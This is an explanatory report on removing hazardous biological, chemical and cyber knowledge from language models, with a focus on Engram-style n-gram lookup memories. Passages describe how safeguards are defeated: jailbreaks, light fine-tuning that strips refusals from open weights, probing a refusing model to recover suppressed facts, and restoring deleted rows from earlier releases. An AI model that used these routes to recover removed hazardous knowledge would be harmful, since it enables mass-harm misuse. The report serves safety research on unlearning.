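# Hazardous knowledge in language models with large lookup memories

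## What it means to remove knowledge from a language model

A large language model is a computer program that predicts the next piece of a text. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers it multiplies and adds as it runs. These weights store what the model can recall without looking it up. Some of that knowledge is dangerous. A model whose training text covered virology or computer security in depth may be able to help someone cause mass harm. Removing such knowledge after training has proved hard, partly because nobody can reliably identify the weights that hold it.

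Some recent models keep a large share of their weights in a lookup memory, a big table of trained vectors from which the model fetches only a few rows for each piece of text. Whether someone could remove knowledge by finding and deleting rows depends on what training stores in the table and what it stores in the model's other weights.

### How a model arrives at "Ottawa"

Given the unfinished sentence "The capital of Canada is", a language model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It replaces each token with a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer adds something to each token's vector, and the running total is that token's hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state of the final token, "is", into a probability for every possible next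 token. If the model has learned the fact, it gives "Ottawa" a high probability.

Each layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, so information about "capital" can reach the hidden state of "Canada". The feed-forward layer then processes each token separately, and much factual recall seems to happen there. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) describes an idealized case using the basketball player Michael Jordan, and the same steps apply to Canada. Once attention has combined "capital" and "Canada" in one hidden state, one set of feed-forward weights responds to the combination and a second set adds a vector that favors "Ottawa". Attention in a later layer then carries the result to the end of the sentence.

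*The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey of memory in language models, writes the feed-forward step as FF(x) = f(x·Kᵀ)·V, where x is the hidden state. The rows of K, the keys, are patterns that the layer compares with x, and f is a simple function that usually sets negative matches to zero. The rows of V, the values, are vectors that the layer adds in proportion to how well their keys match. In an idealized model, one key would match "capital of Canada" and its value would favor "Ottawa".

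Real models represent far more features than they have neurons, as Beckmann notes, so the traces of one fact overlap with those of many others. Researchers also disagree about where models store facts. The survey describes one hypothesis that feed-forward layers encode knowledge and a rival one that attention matters more.

Many large models also use a mixture of experts, which replaces the single feed-forward layer with many smaller ones. A small router picks a few of these experts for each token, so the model can have far more weights than it uses at once. The experts still compute their output from the hidden state. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026), which introduced a lookup memory named Engram, contrasts this "conditional computation" with looking up stored vectors for fixed knowledge.

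### Why refusal is not enough

Hazardous knowledge here means knowledge that would materially help someone cause mass harm, for example with biological, chemical or cyber weapons. The standard safeguard is to train the model to refuse requests for it, often with filters around the model to block what refusals miss. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in the model, so a user who finds the right wording (a "jailbreak") can still extract it. A jailbroken model cannot reveal knowledge it does not contain, which is the case for removal that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) make in *The WMDP Benchmark*.

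A company that runs a model on its own servers can also watch for misuse, patch the model or withdraw it. An open-weight model is harder to protect because anyone can download its weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone with a copy can easily switch off any outside filter. The developer also has no reliable way to recall the copies, and the paper's example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, has more than three million downloads a month. Users can also change the weights. Proud and Fram (2026) write in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* that a small amount of further training, or a single well-chosen edit, is enough to remove a model's refusals.

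Any lasting protection has to be in the weights themselves, and even that can only delay relearning, because someone with enough data and computing power can teach a model anything again. Casper and colleagues accept this and say the realistic goal is to make harmful modification sufficiently onerous.

Developers can keep dangerous text out of the training data. Casper and colleagues cite one filtering method that used less than 1% of the model's training compute, although it also threw out many harmless documents. But filtering can't remove knowledge from a model that has already been trained. Removing that knowledge has drawbacks too, because vaccine researchers use the same biology and people defending networks use the same security knowledge. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) raises a further concern that a model might reconstruct a lost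 capability by recombining the harmless knowledge it kept.

### The WMDP benchmark

To test whether hazardous knowledge has been removed, researchers need a measure they can publish without revealing that knowledge. The usual choice is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Li and colleagues from the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and about twenty other organizations built it in 2024 and spent more than $200,000 on it.

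The questions deliberately cover the precursors, neighbors and components of the dangerous material instead of the material itself. At least two experts from different organizations checked each question, and the team removed anything that reviewers flagged as sensitive. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25% on average. A model that scores near 25% shows no sign of the knowledge, at least in this format. A high score is harder to interpret, because a model may have the facts but be unable to combine them into a working plan.

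Current models score well above chance. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports that four open-weight models scored 78.1% to 86.4% on the biology part, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports scores of 58.6% to 78.2% on chemistry for the models it compares.

Researchers nearly always report a second score beside WMDP, from MMLU, a general exam that covers dozens of school and professional subjects, because one could bring any model down to 25% on WMDP by damaging its abilities across the board. Li and colleagues also introduced a removal method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), and their results for Zephyr-7B, a small open model, show how to read the two scores together.

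| Test | Questions | Zephyr-7B | Zephyr-7B after RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 1,273 | 63.7% | 31.2% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 1,987 | 44.0% | 28.2% |
| WMDP chemistry | 408 | 45.8% | 45.8% |
| MMLU | – | 58.1% | 57.1% |

RMU trains the model toward two goals at once. On hazardous text, it pushes the hidden states at one layer toward a fixed random vector, scaled up so that later layers can extract little useful information from it. On ordinary text, it keeps the hidden states close to what they were. Chemistry scores did not change because Li and colleagues left chemistry out, unsure whether the benefit would justify the damage. LLMU, an older method they tried on the same model, failed. It lowered the biology score only to 59.5% while reducing the MMLU score to 44.7%.

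Removing knowledge can damage a model's performance in individual subjects in ways that its overall MMLU score doesn't show. After RMU, Zephyr's score on MMLU's virology questions fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about the level of random guessing, and its computer security score fell from 65% to 45%. A developer would want to keep this introductory knowledge, but these are the MMLU subjects closest to the knowledge targeted for removal.

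### Unlearning, editing and hiding

RMU is a form of unlearning, which means changing a trained model to remove chosen knowledge. Barez and colleagues' definition also requires performance on unrelated tasks to stay the same. Knowledge editing is narrower and changes a trained model's answer on a chosen fact. An edited model might complete the sentence about Canada with "Toronto", while a properly unlearned one would be no more able to name Canada's capital than an invented country's.

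Both are easier if one knows which parts of the model to change. Localization is the search for the parts that a piece of knowledge depends on. A common method is ablation, which means switching a part off to see what it contributes. Suppose that with one feed-forward layer switched off, the model no longer gives "Ottawa" as the capital of Canada but still gives "Paris" for France. That layer matters for the Canadian fact, but the fact may also be stored elsewhere, and may be recoverable even if the layer is deleted.

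A model may score low after unlearning because the knowledge is no longer in its weights (removal), or because the knowledge is still there but the model does not express it (suppression). A tester might distinguish the two by training the model on related facts. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 four-option questions about capital cities correctly before unlearning and 25 afterward, the same as guessing. The tester then trains it briefly on the capitals of countries not covered by the questions, and its score rises to 80. Learning the capitals of Peru and Kenya does not reveal the capital of Canada, so the training cannot have taught the model the answers, and they must still have been in the weights. If the score had stayed near 25, removal would be the better explanation, though poorly done retraining could produce the same result.

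Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, ran tests of this design and recovered at least 88% of the earlier accuracy on knowledge from the models' original training. They also define removal exactly. Let Y be the correct answer to a question, θ the trained weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The method has fully removed the answer only if I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. For example, if Canada had chosen Kingston as its capital and the training text had reflected that, the unlearned weights should differ only by the ordinary randomness of training. The definition makes sense only for answers that nobody could work out from other knowledge. Deeb and Roger's example is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949.

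A simpler check is the relearning test, in which the tester trains the unlearned model further, often on the deleted material itself, and sees whether the knowledge returns faster than a model could learn it from scratch. Deeb and Roger object that there is no reliable baseline for how fast is too fast. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) constructs mathematical examples in which the information is gone by a formal standard, yet a single training step restores the performance. Quick recovery on the deleted material is therefore evidence, but not proof, that the knowledge was only suppressed. The examples also show that removal does not guarantee tamper resistance, which *DETER* (2026) defines as the difficulty of recovering the suppressed capability through further training. A developer releasing open weights needs tamper resistance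 as well as removal.

Some methods called unlearning don't try to remove knowledge from the model. In *ICCU*, Pan and Wang (2026) turn each deletion request into written refusal rules, which the system checks when it receives a question. On two open models, the rules blocked more than 93% of WMDP questions in each subject and under 4% of MMLU questions. This approach may suit a company that controls its own servers, but the weights are unchanged, so anyone who has them can run the model without the rules.

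Suppression can also be trained into the weights, where it is harder to spot. Proud and Fram trained two copies of the open model Qwen3-8B to refuse geography questions, and both refused all 159 in the test, including "What is the capital of Canada?" A much smaller model then proposed candidate answers, such as Toronto, Vancouver and Ottawa, and the refusing model judged each one yes or no. When the right answer was on the list, the refusing model's yes/no probabilities picked it out 90.8% of the time on average, against 96.2% for the original model, so the refusal training had not erased the facts. An attacker would have gained little from this method, however, because the small model's own top choice was right slightly more often across all 159 questions (85.2% against 83.7%).

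### Three places to keep a fact

In most models, the fact about Ottawa is stored somewhere in the backbone, which is everything except a lookup memory and consists mainly of the attention and feed-forward layers. Proud and Fram attribute their difficulty with localization partly to training, which spreads related concepts across weights that many other abilities also use.

Knowledge may also be stored in a lookup memory, which is part of the model and is distributed with its weights. The model reads only a few rows of this memory for each token. In Engram, the last few tokens of the text determine which rows the model fetches, and a gate, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the fetched vector enters the computation. For example, the phrase "capital of Canada" could in principle retrieve a row that makes the model more likely to output "Ottawa".

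The fact can also be stored outside the weights, in documents or database records that the model reads while answering, such as an encyclopedia entry on Canada. Anyone who controls this external store can delete the entry, and the model can then no longer read it there.

The same fact can be in more than one of these places. Clearing the right rows would remove "Ottawa" if it were only in the table, but if the backbone had learned it too, the model might still answer correctly or recover the answer after a little training. The experiments above show how hard it is to remove knowledge from a backbone, but they can't settle which case is closer to the truth, because Zephyr, Qwen3 and the other language models in them have no lookup memory of this kind. It is still unknown whether a large lookup memory makes hazardous knowledge easier to find and remove, or only moves part of it into the table.

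## How lookup memories work and which models use them

Removing a fact from a lookup memory by deleting rows requires knowing which rows the model fetches when the fact comes up. Lookup memories choose their rows in two main ways. A product-key memory compares the model's hidden state with learned keys. An n-gram memory, such as Engram, calculates row numbers from the last few tokens. Developers have already put n-gram memories into large released models, with tables of 31 billion to 196 billion weights.

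### Product-key memory

A feed-forward layer with more keys and values can store more, but each added key requires another comparison for every token. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (Lample, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2019) introduced a layer that can search a million keys with about 2,000 comparisons.

A small network first turns the hidden state x into a query q, typically a vector of 512 numbers. Suppose for now that every row vᵢ has its own key kᵢ. The layer scores each key by its inner product with the query, q·kᵢ, which is larger the better the two vectors line up. It keeps the best-scoring keys, say 32 of them, and converts their scores into positive weights wᵢ that sum to 1. The output is the weighted sum of the corresponding rows:

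m(x) = Σ wᵢvᵢ

With a million rows, the scoring step would take a million comparisons. Lample and colleagues avoid this by building every key from two halves. Take two lists of 1,000 half-keys each. Every pairing of a half-key from the first list with one from the second is the address of one row, so 2,000 half-keys address 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 rows. The layer also splits the query into two halves, q₁ and q₂. If cᵢ is a half-key from the first list and c′ⱼ one from the second, the score of row (i, j) is

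q₁·cᵢ + q₂·c′ⱼ

The layer compares q₁ with the first list and q₂ with the second, which takes 2,000 comparisons of half-length vectors, and keeps the 32 best half-keys from each. It then adds the two half-key scores in each of the 32 × 32 = 1,024 pairings and picks the 32 pairings with the highest totals. This shortcut always finds the same rows as a full search. If 32 half-keys in a list score higher than a given one, replacing it with any of them produces a higher-scoring address, so no address containing the weaker half-key can be in the overall top 32.

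In the prompt "The capital of Canada is", the hidden state at "Canada" might match half-key 17 in the first list and half-key 604 in the second. The layer would then fetch row (17, 604), along with 31 other rows.

In their main experiments, Lample and colleagues used 512 half-keys per list, for a table of 262,144 rows. Four "heads" searched the table, each with its own query network and half-keys, so the layer fetched up to 128 rows per token. Different heads rarely chose the same rows for the same input. Training changes only the rows that the layer fetches. The team trained models on 28 billion words of news and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A 12-layer model with one memory in place of a feed-forward layer reached a perplexity of 15.6 and ran about twice as fast as a 24-layer model without a memory, which reached 16.0.

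Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Layers at Scale*, made the design much larger at Meta. Their largest table had 64 million rows and 128 billion weights, attached to a backbone of 1.3 billion weights. They replaced three feed-forward layers with memory layers that all read from one shared table. Replacing more than three made the model worse, which suggests that it needs ordinary layers as well as lookups. They also added a gate to the output, but theirs sets a separate strength for each number in the vector.

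Neither team tested removal, but setting one row of Meta's table to zero would delete its contents for all three layers that share the table and leave every other row unchanged. Changing a half-key would be far less precise, because in the million-row example each half-key is part of the addresses of 1,000 rows.

### Engram, step by step

Researchers at Peking University and the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced Engram in January 2026, in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*. Engram uses a fixed rule, rather than learned keys, to turn the last few tokens into row numbers. The model learns only what the rows contain and how to use them. The steps below follow Engram at the token "Canada" in "The capital of Canada is", treating each word as one token.

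The first step merges tokens that differ only in form. Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, often assign unrelated numbers to "Apple" and "apple". Engram uses a precomputed table P to give both the same number, x′ₜ = P(xₜ), where xₜ is the token at position t. This shrinks a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens by 23%. For example, 54 tokens, including capital and accented forms, all become a plain "a".

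Engram then takes the short phrases that end at the current token. These are suffix n-grams, where n is the number of tokens:

gₜ,ₙ = (x′ₜ₋ₙ₊₁, …, x′ₜ)

With n-grams of two and three tokens, the phrases at "Canada" are "of canada" and "capital of canada".

A table can't have a separate row for every possible phrase. The compressed vocabulary has about 99,000 tokens, which allows roughly a million billion three-token phrases. Engram therefore uses a hash function, a fixed piece of arithmetic that converts any phrase into a row number within the size of the table. For phrase length n and hash head k, the row number z and the fetched vector e are

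zₜ,ₙ,ₖ = φₙ,ₖ(gₜ,ₙ) and eₜ,ₙ,ₖ = Eₙ,ₖ[zₜ,ₙ,ₖ]

where φ is the hash function and E is the table.

A simpler hash, which the Chinese company Meituan uses in its LongCat-Flash-Lite model, treats the token numbers as the digits of a large number, divides by the number of rows and keeps the remainder. Suppose a vocabulary has 1,000 tokens, "of" is token 12 and "Canada" is token 345. The phrase "of Canada" becomes 12,345. In a table with 613 rows, the remainder is 85, so the phrase gets row 85. But an unrelated phrase made of tokens 11 and 732 becomes 11,732, which also leaves a remainder of 85, so the two phrases have to share a row. This is called a hash collision.

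Using several hash heads reduces the problem. A second table with 619 rows puts "of Canada" in row 584 and the other phrase in row 590, so the model can still tell them apart. For each phrase length, Engram typically uses eight heads, each with its own table. Two phrases may collide in one head, but they are very unlikely to collide in all eight. The contents for a phrase are spread over several rows, some of which it shares with other phrases.

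Engram joins the fetched vectors end to end into one long vector eₜ. With two phrase lengths and eight heads, that makes 16 pieces. Two learned matrices then convert eₜ into a key and a value:

kₜ = W_K·eₜ and vₜ = W_V·eₜ

The key decides how much of the value to use. Engram compares it with the hidden state hₜ, which by then includes information from earlier in the text, and calculates the gate:

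αₜ = σ(RMSNorm(hₜ)·RMSNorm(kₜ) / √d)

RMSNorm rescales a vector to a standard size, d is the number of entries in the hidden state, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Leaving aside any learned scaling, the quantity inside σ is √d times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. In the paper's main models d is 2,560, so the gate is sensitive to small changes in the cosine. Its value is about 0.93 at a cosine of 0.05, 0.5 when the vectors are at right angles, and about 0.07 at a cosine of −0.05. A low value suppresses a fetched vector that doesn't fit, for instance because of a collision or a phrase with several meanings.

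The gated value is αₜ·vₜ. The original design then mixes it with the gated values from three, six and nine tokens earlier, when the longest phrases have three tokens. Finally, Engram adds the result Y to the running total that passes through the layers:

H ← H + Y

Attention and the experts then operate on the new total. If the rows for "capital of canada" contain something that favors "Ottawa", it enters the rest of the model through this addition.

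DeepSeek's backbones carry four parallel versions of the hidden state, or branches. All four use the same fetched rows and the same W_V, but each has its own W_K and so its own gate. A model with Engram in two layers therefore calculates eight gates for every token, and a row can contribute almost nothing in one branch but strongly in another.

How much the table helps also depends on which layer it is placed at. At the first layer, the hidden state contains little context for the gate to use. By a late layer, the backbone has already done much of the computation that the table could have replaced. When DeepSeek's researchers tried a single Engram module at each layer of a 12-layer model in turn, layer 2 gave the best predictions. Splitting the same number of weights between layers 2 and 6 gave slightly better results.

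### What determines the address

An Engram address depends only on the input tokens. Anyone with the tokenizer and the hash functions can list the rows for "capital of Canada" without running the model, and further training does not change which rows are listed. A product-key address depends on the hidden state, so finding it requires running the model on a particular text, and the same phrase may lead to different rows in another text. Further training can also change the address, because it can alter the backbone, the query network and the half-keys.

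The fixed address makes an n-gram memory much easier to search, but only by wording. "Canada's capital", "the Canadian seat of government" and a French translation all contain different phrases from "capital of Canada", so they fetch different rows. If the table stores the fact at all, it may store it several times. In a product-key memory, different wordings that produce similar hidden states can fetch the same rows. A single deletion might then cover many wordings, but the right rows would be harder to find.

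The rows an n-gram memory fetches also depend only on the last few tokens. In the text "Canada is a large country. Its capital is", Engram with phrases of up to three tokens looks up "capital is" and "its capital is" at the final "is". It would fetch the same rows if the first sentence were about Peru. The information that distinguishes Ottawa from Lima must therefore come through the hidden state, either from the backbone's own knowledge or from rows fetched earlier, at the word "Canada". The gate depends on this wider context, but it can only scale the fetched vector up or down. A product-key memory can fetch different rows for the two countries, because attention may already have brought "Canada" or "Peru" into the hidden state at "is".

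All of this follows from the formulas. The papers that introduced these designs report tests of how well the models predict text and answer questions, but report no attempts to delete hazardous knowledge.

### Why engineers want large tables

A lookup table adds weights to a model with almost no extra computation per token. An ordinary feed-forward layer multiplies by every one of its weights for every token. A mixture of experts avoids some of this work but still has to compute with the experts it picks. An n-gram memory fetches the same number of rows whether its tables have a thousand rows or a billion. A product-key memory has more to search as it grows, but a hundred times as many rows need only ten times as many half-keys.

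Lookups may also reduce the computation the backbone has to do. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* illustrates this with an earlier study of how a language model processes "Diana, Princess of Wales". At the last word, the first two layers represent only Wales, a country in the United Kingdom. The model represents a royal title by layer 4 and Diana herself only at layer 6. The phrase is always the same, so a table could in principle supply the result in one step.

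Engineers still have to decide how much of a model to make a table. DeepSeek's researchers studied this by fixing both the total number of weights, P_tot, and the number that the model uses for each token, P_act. The difference is the budget of inactive weights:

P_sparse = P_tot − P_act

They gave a fraction ρ of this budget to experts and the rest to Engram, and trained models with different values of ρ at total sizes of 5.7 billion and 9.9 billion weights. They compared the models by validation loss, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better.

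The loss forms a U when plotted against ρ. It was lowest when Engram had about 20% to 25% of the inactive weights. In the larger models, it fell from 1.7248 with experts alone to 1.7109 near the best split. A model with about 60% of the inactive weights in Engram did roughly as well as one with no table. The researchers think the loss rises at both ends because a model with only experts wastes computation on rebuilding fixed phrases, while a model with too large a table lacks the computation for anything that depends on context.

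Two later papers support the U-shape but limit what one can conclude from it. At Meituan, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared n-gram tables with extra experts in *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models*. Tables were the better use of weights only once a model already had many experts. The researchers recommend giving the table no more than half of the model's total weights. This limit is looser than DeepSeek's best split, though DeepSeek's figure counts only inactive weights. Tables helped more in wider models and less in models with more than 20 of Meituan's double-sized layers.

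In *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test for Alibaba's Qwen models. Loss was again lowest with about a quarter of the weights in the table, at 1.197 compared with 1.202 without a table. But the models with tables showed no clear improvement on benchmarks. On the general exam MMLU, the model with the lowest loss scored 67.71%, while the model with experts alone scored 68.25%. The best split for predicting text may therefore not be the best for answering questions.

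The results were better when the Qwen team added a table without removing any experts. MMLU rose from 62.78% to 64.14% with the smallest table they tried and to 64.85% with the largest, which had ten times as many rows. Loss fell steadily as the table grew, but mathematics scores peaked early and then declined. Scores on C-Eval, a Chinese-language exam, kept rising, from 66.91% without a table to 74.94% with the largest. DeepSeek's researchers also found that loss kept falling as they enlarged a table on a fixed backbone, up to about 13 billion extra weights. Larger tables cost little to run, so developers have a reason to keep expanding them.

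### Released models with n-gram memories

Three companies have built large models with n-gram memories. Their tables hold between a quarter and almost half of all the weights.

| Model | Developer | Backbone weights | Table weights | Table's share | Where the table enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Lite | Meituan | 37.1 billion | 31.4 billion | 46% | Input, before the first layer |
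| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Alibaba | 125 billion | 51 billion | 29% | Layer 2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | DeepSeek | 552 billion | 196 billion | 26% | Layers 2 and 15 |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026, has the largest table of the three. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), describes two Engram modules in the model. Each module looks up phrases of two, three and four tokens, using eight hash heads for each phrase length. Each head has a table of about 16 million rows, with 256 numbers in each row.

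- Rows per module: 3 phrase lengths × 8 heads × 16 million = 384 million
- Weights per module: 384 million × 256 = 98.3 billion
- Weights in both modules: 2 × 98.3 billion = 196.6 billion

For each token, the model fetches one row per head and phrase length, or 24 rows per module and 48 in all. Together they hold 12,288 numbers out of 196.6 billion. At "Canada" in the example sentence, the phrases are "of canada", "capital of canada" and "the capital of canada". Clearing everything stored under those three phrases would require changing 48 rows, each of which other phrases may also use.

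DeepSeek made few changes to the original Engram design. It dropped the step that mixes in values from earlier tokens, because the gain was too small to justify the added complexity. To save memory, it also trained the table with a different optimizer (the procedure that adjusts weights during training).

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has a single n-gram layer, which also uses several hash heads and a gate. Qiu and colleagues tested seven positions for it, from the first layer to the 25th, and two ways of splitting it between layers. Every option improved on a model without a table, by similar amounts. They chose layer 2 because the computer can fetch the rows while the first layer is running. They also tried merging similar tokens, as Engram does, and found no consistent benefit.

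LongCat-Flash-Lite is simpler. Liu and colleagues average each token's initial vector, called its embedding, with vectors for the phrases that end at the token:

e = (E₀(t) + Σ Wₙ,ₖ·Eₙ,ₖ[row]) / ((N − 1)K + 1)

Here E₀(t) is the token's ordinary embedding, N is the longest phrase length and K is the number of hash heads. The sum runs over every phrase length from 2 to N and every head, and each W is a learned matrix that converts a short row to full length. There is no gate to block an unsuitable row before it enters the backbone.

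In early experiments, the output of the first attention layer was about ten times as large as the averaged vector and masked the vector's contribution. Scaling the vector up fixed this. Liu and colleagues then trained a second model with extra experts in place of the whole table. Partway through training, the version with the table scored higher on 9 of 11 benchmarks.

Google's Gemma 3n uses a related design called per-layer embeddings, in which each layer has its own table and the current token alone determines the row. When Liu and colleagues compared this design with an n-gram memory of the same size, the n-gram memory predicted text better.

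### Storing the table outside the accelerator

Large models run on accelerators, such as graphics processing units (GPUs), whose memory is fast but scarce. The server's ordinary memory, called host memory, is cheaper and more plentiful but takes longer to reach. Moving experts to host memory is difficult because the router picks them based on the hidden state, so the server can't determine which ones it needs until the model reaches their layer. With an n-gram memory, the server can calculate the row numbers as soon as it has the tokens, then fetch the rows while the accelerator works on the earlier layers.

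DeepSeek's researchers measured the slowdown from a lookup memory by attaching an Engram table of 100 billion weights to two smaller models and keeping the whole table in host memory. The model with 4 billion weights slowed by 1.9%, from 9,032 to 8,858 tokens per second, and the model with 8 billion slowed by 2.8%. This setup was deliberately unfavorable. A few phrases account for most lookups in ordinary text, so a server could instead keep the rows for those phrases on the accelerator and put rarely used rows on slower storage, even a solid-state drive.

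Operators of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash already move its Engram tables to host memory. The tables take up 183 of the model's 476 gibibytes (a gibibyte is slightly more than a gigabyte), according to vLLM's *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, a guide to running the model with the widely used open-source program vLLM. The tables hold 26% of the weights but take up 38% of the storage because DeepSeek stores the experts at lower precision. On one type of AMD accelerator, moving the tables to host memory lets the model run on two accelerators instead of four. According to the guide, the move doesn't change the model's output on several other accelerators.

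Even when the table is kept in host memory, it is part of the model, not an external store. Its rows are trained vectors, unreadable as text, that the backbone learned to use during training. Some models with such tables can run without a data center. For example, a Mac with 128 gigabytes of memory can run a third-party version of a LongCat-Flash-Lite variant, available for download from Hugging Face's *LongCat Flash Lite Sparse 8bit* page.

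Open release also makes deletions easier to undo. On October 17, 2026, DeepSeek published new weights for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with the same architecture and tokenizer, and vLLM lists both versions. If a developer deleted rows in such an update, the addresses would presumably stay the same, and a user could copy the old rows back from the earlier release. How well the restored rows worked would depend on how much the backbone had changed.

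## The main views on whether lookup memories make removal easier

Four arguments bear on whether deleting rows from a lookup memory would remove hazardous knowledge. Most of the researchers who made them were writing about other kinds of model, so applying the arguments to a table like Engram's often requires an inference those researchers did not make.

### Knowledge with an address can be deleted there

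Singh points out in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) that an ordinary language model has no single place where it keeps a fact such as Canada's capital. One remedy is to store knowledge in a separate memory where each piece has an address. Deleting what is stored at an address then works, provided that the developer can find the address, the rest of the model doesn't hold a second copy, nothing else the model needs shares the address, and the model still runs properly once the address is empty.

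External stores come closest to meeting these conditions, and the idea is older than Engram. *Facts as Experts* (2020) connected a language model to a readable memory of facts and changed the model's answers by editing that memory, without further training.

The condition about second copies is the hardest to meet, because a model can also learn the facts in its store from its training text. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, try to prevent this. They distinguish common knowledge, such as the fact that Napoleon had a mother and was born somewhere, from specific knowledge, such as her name and the town. Common knowledge is useful in many contexts, so they leave it in the weights. Specific knowledge goes into a database, in entries such as (Napoleon, birthplace) → Ajaccio. They then insert database lookups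 into the training text and leave the returned values out of the training loss:

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over every position t that is not part of a returned value

Here p is the probability the model gives to the correct token xₜ. Training lowers L, but the model cannot lower L by predicting "Ajaccio" from its weights, so it learns to consult the database instead. Zhao and colleagues conclude that unlearning becomes a simple operation on the database.

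Singh's own system, INLAY, applies the same idea to corrections. The language model stays frozen, and each correction is a row in a table beside it. The row contains the tokens of the new answer and a key that matches relevant questions. When a question matches, INLAY raises the scores of those tokens as the model writes. Deleting the row removes the correction "with no residual trace in model weights", because the weights never changed. *Engram Injection* (2026) similarly deletes added facts by removing their units from a separate bank of memories.

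Both systems delete only what someone has added. If an INLAY row says that Canada's capital is Toronto, deleting the row brings back "Ottawa", which is still in the frozen model. Singh also warns that anyone who can easily delete a row can also easily write a false one.

Engram applies the separation to knowledge that a model learns during its main training. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* argues that predicting text involves two tasks, reasoning and recalling knowledge, and that names and set phrases are fixed enough to look up. It describes Engram as "structurally separating static pattern storage from dynamic computation". The paper argues for this separation on the grounds that it improves performance with little overhead, and it uses the word "editable" for external stores.

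*EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) goes further and proposes using the table itself as an "editable knowledge interface". A developer would change rows and leave the backbone alone, which would change the model's facts but not its general abilities. This hope is based partly on DeepSeek's finding that switching off Engram's output hurt factual recall far more than reading comprehension.

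They also explain why editing rows is difficult. Rows belong to phrases, so an edit can miss other wordings of the fact, just as a deletion can. Two edits may also need opposite changes to the same row, and the row for a short or common phrase affects many unrelated texts.

EngramEdit, a method by Cai and colleagues, generates several wordings of each fact and calculates all the row changes together, with a larger penalty for changing rows that other texts often use. They designed it to replace facts, not remove them. A developer could presumably use the same procedure to make the model uncertain about Canada's capital instead of confident that it is Toronto.

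### Clearing one place leaves copies elsewhere

Ordinary training adjusts every weight that could have improved a prediction, wherever it is in the model, and has no rule that confines a fact to one place. Each time a model with Engram trains on the phrase "capital of Canada is Ottawa", both the rows and the backbone can change, so clearing the rows could leave a second copy of the fact in the backbone.

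The main evidence for this argument comes from models without large lookup memories. Deeb and Roger's retraining test recovered most of the unlearned answers. They considered whether the unlearning methods had been too gentle, since the methods also had to preserve the model's other abilities. When they allowed more damage to those abilities, retraining still recovered the answers.

Their result doesn't show where the surviving information was, but Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) suggest in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* that some of it is in the tokens' initial vectors, or embeddings. Unlearning methods usually change the feed-forward layers and ignore the embeddings. But the embedding of "Hogwarts" may already contain information about Harry Potter, which could help a model relearn the subject. Ignoring the embeddings may also force a method to make larger, more damaging changes elsewhere.

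An embedding table is a lookup table with one row per token, and an n-gram memory extends the idea to phrases. Suslik and colleagues wrote only about ordinary embeddings, but their argument also applies to Engram. An n-gram memory adds another place to store knowledge and keeps the existing ones. If a developer cleared the rows for "capital of Canada", the model would still have its embeddings, its feed-forward layers and the rows for every other phrase about Ottawa.

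The EMBER method also treats each embedding as a mixture. It splits the vector for a word such as "wand" into several components and subtracts only those related to Harry Potter. Hash collisions make it likely that Engram's rows are mixtures too. If so, deleting a whole row would remove harmless content along with the target.

Localization can also mislead a developer about where a fact is stored. Singh cites a 2023 paper by Peter Hase and colleagues on causal tracing, a technique for identifying the layers that matter when a model recalls a fact. Hase and colleagues found that editing other layers often changed the fact equally well. A successful edit to a layer is therefore weak evidence that the fact is stored there.

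The same caution applies to a lookup memory. If someone changes a few rows and the model starts to answer "Toronto", the successful edit doesn't show whether the rows contained "Ottawa" before the change or the new rows are overriding an "Ottawa" still stored in the backbone.

None of this makes removal impossible. EMBER is a removal method, and Suslik and colleagues combine it with methods that edit feed-forward layers. But a developer would have to remove the knowledge from every part of the model that holds a usable copy, not just the table.

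### Training decides where knowledge goes

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, agree that ordinary training mixes hazardous knowledge with everything else. They propose changing the training so that text about a hazardous subject can update only one designated part of the model, and the rest of the model learns to work without that part. The developer can later remove it. They assume only that the model has units of parameters that can be removed whole, so the designated part could be of almost any kind.

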